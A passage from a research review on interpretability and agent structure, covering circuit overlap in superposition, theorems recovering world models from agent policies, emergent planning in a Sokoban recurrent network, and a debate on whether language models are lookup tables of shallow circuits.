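To limit this noise, the construction represents each neuron of a small circuit by several neurons in the large network. Two neurons from different circuits may share at most one of these large-network neurons. With 4,000 circuits and five copies of each neuron, every circuit uses 50 of the 10,000 neurons in a layer, and every neuron serves 20 circuits on average. Two circuits share an average of 0.25 neurons per layer, which gives an overlap score of about 0.0025. But every circuit uses every MLP block, so the overlap is 1 when measured in whole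 blocks.

This imaginary network would show the same contrast between components and neurons that Li and Subramani found, even if its circuits shared no operations. But packing is probably not the whole explanation in real models. Han and colleagues found that even tasks from different cognitive domains shared important neurons about 60 times as often as expected by chance, and randomly placed circuits would not overlap that much.

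Looking at single neurons does not always separate packed operations either. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a small trained network in which every neuron helps compute every output, although each output is a different logical operation. That network has only one layer of computation, so noise cannot return in later layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* tentatively predicts that each circuit in a deeper network uses few neurons, because any connection that lets in a signal also lets in noise.

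### Telling the explanations apart

Three experiments should give different results depending on why two circuits overlap:

| Experiment | Same operation reused | General infrastructure | Different operations packed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the shared parts and test an unrelated task | Little harm | Much harm | Harm if the parts are large |
| Compare the circuits in finer units, such as neurons or directions | Overlap remains | Overlap remains | Overlap mostly disappears |
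| Copy an intermediate result from one task into the other | Answer changes as predicted | No specific change | No specific change |

Copying an intermediate result from one task to another is the most direct test of reuse, because it works only if both tasks represent the result in the same way. Feldhus and colleagues ran this kind of test when they transferred judgements. Merullo and colleagues' repair is similar, but they wrote the signal themselves instead of copying it from the other task.

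Running one task's circuit on another task can be misleading if the circuit is made of large parts. In the imaginary network with 4,000 circuits, a set containing every MLP block would be perfectly faithful on all tasks, because it would include all the circuits. The test is more informative when the parts are single connections, particularly when the circuit fails on unrelated tasks, as in Kisako and colleagues' comparison of calculation and grammar.

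Deleting an attention head can show that it is important without showing what it does (*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, 2026), so deleting the same heads in two tasks shows only that both tasks need them. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose eight heads in a small model using prompts made of repeated symbols, where the number of each symbol influenced the answer. They then gave the model sixteen reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Deleting the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads matter for both tasks, but they may not count evidence in either.

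### Overlap, shared information and modules

The overlap of two circuits does not measure the algorithmic mutual information of the task solutions. If the 4,000 packed circuits are unrelated, two of the solutions they produce share almost no information, although both depend on every MLP block. Packing uses fewer neurons but doesn't reduce the total information. *Circuits in Superposition* notes that the large network's shortest description must be at least as long as those of the small networks combined, which holds as long as the small networks are unrelated. Two circuits can also share a great deal of information but few parts, as when Csordás and colleagues' network learned addition twice with largely separate weights. The overlap score also counts an attention head and an MLP block with thousands of neurons as one component each, so a component does not correspond to a fixed number of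 bits.

Overlap does not measure modularity either, because it does not account for the information that passes between a circuit and the rest of the network. Two tasks could have identical circuits because they call one subroutine with a narrow interface, or because both depend on the same densely connected components. Merullo and colleagues came closer to testing an interface when they changed the signal from the inhibition heads and correctly predicted how the mover heads would respond. But they studied only this signal and did not measure how much other information the mover heads receive.

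## World models and planners: recovered from behaviour and sought inside agents

The agent structure problem is mainly about two parts of an agent, a world model and a planner. Some researchers have used only a successful policy's behaviour to prove how much information about its environment the policy must contain. Others have looked for a world model and a planner inside networks that learned a puzzle game without having either built in.

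### Information needed for control

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved an early result of the first kind. Their controller tries to make the state of a system more predictable, which means lowering its entropy. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the state, and a closed-loop controller measures it first. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* gives the theorem as

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

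Here X is the state before the controller acts, C is the controller, and ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction that open-loop control can achieve. Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore reduce entropy by at most one extra bit, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* states.

Suppose the system is a coin that shows heads or tails with equal probability, and the controller can only leave it or turn it over. If the controller can't see the coin, neither choice makes the result more predictable, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that sees the coin can always make it show heads, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the coin ends up showing tails one time in ten. The coin's entropy then falls by only 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between the coin and the sensor's reading.

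The theorem covers a single step and requires information only about the system's present state. A world model must also predict what actions will do.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one can reconstruct the dynamics of an environment from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probability P of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s does not change over time.

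The agent is a policy that receives a goal as an additional input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume that the policy is deterministic, but they assume nothing about how the agent works inside.

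To estimate P, they give the agent a goal that involves taking action a in state s many times, returning to s after each attempt. The agent's first action commits it to one of two ways to succeed. For example, if it moves left, s′ must follow at most r times, and if it moves right, s′ must follow more than r times. A good agent chooses whichever is more likely to succeed.

Suppose P is 0.3 and there are ten attempts. The probability that s′ follows at most twice is 0.38, and at most three times, 0.65. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. Someone who sees only this switch can conclude that P is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 0.001 wide. Repeating the procedure for every s, a and s′ gives a complete model of the dynamics.

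A less than optimal agent may switch at the wrong value of r. Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is still at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt uses two subgoals and the first action uses one, so 500 attempts require a depth of 1,001. Some values:

| P | δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.068 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.022 |
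| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.065 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.0015 |

In the third row, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent could, but its choices still reveal P fairly accurately. In the last row, the possible error is larger than P itself, so the agent need not have learned how likely this rare outcome is.

The result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can use the agent's choices to set any limit on an individual probability.

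They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any agent. Still, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal depth at which the agent's success rate was on average within 4% of the best possible.

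*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that act partly at random. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two ways of succeeding has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choice reveals nothing about P. The paper also reduces the number of goals the agent must master by using only choices between two sequences of subgoals.

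### What the recovered model does not locate

An observer recovers the model by running a procedure on the agent's choices. In the example with ten attempts, the optimal agent chooses "more than r" for r = 0, 1 and 2, and "at most r" for r = 3 to 10. A lookup table could store these eleven choices, one per row. An observer can estimate P from the rows together, but no single row contains P, and looking up an action does not use P. A table for all goals would be enormous, but the theorem does not limit size.

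Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows a world model is "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", for example in planning. They compare their procedure with probing a network's activations, and point out that theirs works without access to the network's weights. Because it doesn't use the weights, it cannot find a component inside the network, so Wentworth's demand for a subsystem with a narrow interface remains unmet.

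The recovered model also need not be a part shared by the task solutions. The agent's first action for one value of r gives a single comparison, and estimating P takes many comparisons.

### How much a policy for one goal reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked how much an optimal policy for a single goal reveals about its environment. The environment is of the same kind, with n states and m actions. The goal is to maximise reward over time, where the reward depends on the state and varies between states. The policy has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Someone who initially considers all transition probabilities equally plausible gains exactly n log m bits of information about the environment by learning which policy is optimal.

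The proof relies mainly on a symmetry between policies. Suppose the first of two policies is optimal in some environment. If the effects of their two actions are swapped in every state where they differ, the second policy becomes optimal, because its actions now have the effects that the first policy's actions had. Swapping preserves the volume of a set of environments, and ties occur only in a set of zero volume, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of their original volume, which gives log mⁿ = n log m bits.

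With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁶ policies, or about 4.3 billion, and the optimal one provides 16 × 2 = 32 bits. Each of the 64 combinations of a state and an action has 16 possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to one, so specifying the whole environment takes 64 × 15 = 960 independent probabilities. Stating them exactly would take infinitely many bits. At ten bits each, or about three decimal places, they take 9,600 bits, 300 times as many as the policy provides. Doubling the number of states would double the number of bits the policy provides but roughly quadruple the number of probabilities.

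The 32 bits are also the full length of the policy when it is written as a table with two bits for each state. Every bit in this table gives information about the environment, but the table contains no planner or separate model. Harwood and colleagues state that they make no claims about the form of an internal world model.

The result holds even if reward comes after a single step, as long as the agent can start in any state. This is consistent with the finding that agents with next-step goals reveal no limits on individual probabilities. The 32 bits consist of comparisons, such as which of four actions is best in a given state, and a comparison does not limit how likely any single outcome is.

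The exact figure depends on what someone considers plausible beforehand. It holds if they favour no action over another, but someone who already knows that the first action is always best learns nothing from the policy. Harwood and colleagues would like to prove a similar result for algorithmic mutual information. Such a result could not give n log m bits for every environment, because an environment can have a huge number of states but a simple optimal policy, as in Connect Four.

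### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that learns the game by trial and error. It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in world model or search procedure, yet it performs about as well as systems that have both built in. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before every move.

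Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find plans, they trained linear probes, classifiers that predict a property from weighted sums of a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Also giving them the activations for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

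The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first forms an obvious but impossible route, then replaces it with a longer one that works.

Probes can detect information that a network does not use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one of the boxes. On the short route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that leads into it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, in percent, compared with edits based on untrained, random probes:

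| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edits | Box's route | Box's route, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits sent the agent along the long route in about three out of ten levels, so disruption alone explains some of the successes. But the targeted edits marked only the first step of that route, and the network had to compute the rest. This suggests that its planning uses the same stored arrows that the probes read.

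The plan also improves when the agent has more time before it moves. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, giving it 15 more memory updates, the probes predicted its later moves better. During training, this extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point when the probes could first read its plans well. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that, in an earlier test, feeding a DRC network the first observation ten times improved its success rate by 4.7%.

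### Where the network keeps the rules

Taufeeque and colleagues examined another network of the same design and found the plan without using probes. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, a map of the whole board, and many of these channels each represent one direction of movement. If a "box right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels represent moves to be made much later, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 represent paths. The others mostly represent the next action or the positions of targets, boxes and the agent, or have no clear meaning.

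To test this division, they erased the information a group of channels carried over from the previous step but still let those channels respond to the current board. The success rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. It fell by 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference. The network therefore stores its plan mostly in the path channels. But the test measured only how many levels the network solved, so it does not show whether a network without its plan still has a usable model of the game.

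What the network has learned about the game's dynamics is mostly in the weights that connect these channels. Pushing a box right moves it one square right, and some of the weights copy activity in a "box right" channel to the next square on the right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan extension kernels. Some extend paths forward from boxes, and others extend them backward from targets. Walls produce negative activity that stops a path, and the kernels pass this activity back along the path until the network drops the dead end. If two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers deleted the weights responsible for this suppression and tested the network on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

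This account also made it possible to extend what the network can do. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying its plan extension kernels by 1.4 let it maintain longer paths and solve a level on a 40 × 40 board.

The plan is thus in the activations and the rules are in the weights. Planning and modelling are much harder to separate, because the same weights represent where a push takes a box and extend the search by one step. Deleting them would probably remove both. A textbook planner can run its game code to compute the result of any move, but there is no sign that this network can compute such a result except by extending a path. Flint's algorithm also has no stored world model, but it at least scores models and improves plans in separate routines.

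The agent also evaluates plans in the same channels. Activity spreads from targets as positive values and from obstacles as negative ones, and the strength of this activity determines which route the agent takes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to an unusual value function. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step in training, yet the path channels do not represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one is the first to connect the box with the target, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. Its preference for short routes therefore comes from how the search runs, not from a stored goal.

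Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues predicted. The network is good evidence that training can produce a search process that nobody designed. It is weaker evidence for the compression argument, because much of the reuse comes from the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every square, and a recurrent one applies them again at every update, whether or not training favours reuse. The network was also trained on only one game, so it is not evidence about whether several tasks would share a planner.

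Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar kernels in four other networks that they trained from different starting points. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Recurrent networks can also spread their planning over several moves, in which case the computation behind a single move contains only part of it. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), the best recurrent Sokoban network under a small computing budget had four layers and outperformed the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. A two-layer recurrent network started out behind the four-layer one on one measure but soon caught up, apparently by continuing its computation during later moves.

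### Language models as tables of circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, argues that language models may be capable without having the structure of an agent. In 2019, its author would have expected systems this capable to be almost uncontrollable optimisers that ruthlessly pursue their goals. Since language models did not seem to behave that way, the post proposes that they are huge collections of shallow circuits in superposition. The number of layers in a language model limits how many steps it can perform in sequence to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. On this view, another shallow process selects the circuits by features that are quick to compute.

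Such a collection could pass the length cap that Altair introduced to exclude lookup tables, because one circuit can handle many histories.

Most of the post's evidence is informal. To its author, language models seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to build a complicated new strategy. Their misbehaviour also looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. Both observations fit a table of circuits, but also a planner that searches badly or not very far ahead.

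A network may not have room for as many circuits as the theory needs. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. The earlier calculations on packing suggest a much lower limit, because unrelated circuits together cannot have more weights than the network. If each circuit had 100 weights, the model could hold at most ten billion. The author acknowledges that if the number of circuits grows only polynomially with the size of the network, there may be too few for a world whose possible histories grow exponentially in number.

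Circuits can cover more cases by working in sequence. With 1,000 circuits to choose from at each of ten steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. But one reader pointed out that this weakens the comparison with a table, because simple circuits, like logic gates, can be combined into arbitrary programs. A combination of circuits could therefore be a planner. The post's author conceded that written reasoning allows far more sequential computation and had not worked out how this affects the argument.

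The author expected a bottleneck between passes, since one token carries only about ten bits. Readers replied that later passes can also attend to the model's internal states at earlier positions, which contain much more information. But information from one layer can reach only higher layers at later positions. After about a hundred such steps, no higher layers remain, and the model has to continue through its written tokens. David Mannheim replied that people, too, have a limited short-term memory and rely mostly on shallow heuristics.

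The Sokoban network shows that a network can plan even when each pass is shallow. It has only nine layers of sequential computation for each move, but it keeps its plan in memory and continues to improve it. This finding does not show that language models do the same with their internal states or written reasoning.

Another reader suggested that training might produce many narrow circuits because gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve performance on individual examples, which favours local solutions. Evolution, by contrast, selects for success over a whole lifetime, which rewards mechanisms that help in many situations. Someone objected that evolution also mostly produces narrow intelligence. A further comment connected the theory with the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues describe.

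Readers were more sceptical of the post's conclusions about safety. Its author suggests that safety training could check nearly all the circuits and remove the harmful ones. One critic asked what it would mean for a circuit to be aligned if all it does is add numbers or recall a fact. Another expected this kind of alignment to hold only for inputs similar to those in training.

A different theory with a similar name concerns only behaviour. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. How rare a task is should therefore predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. One suggested test compares chess with a variant whose rules are slightly different. A program with a separate planner, like the one by Murphy and colleagues, needs only new game code to play the variant.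 If a language model played the variant much worse, that would suggest its skill at chess is tied to the usual rules. But it could still have a planner, because a search guided by heuristics learned from ordinary chess would also get worse.
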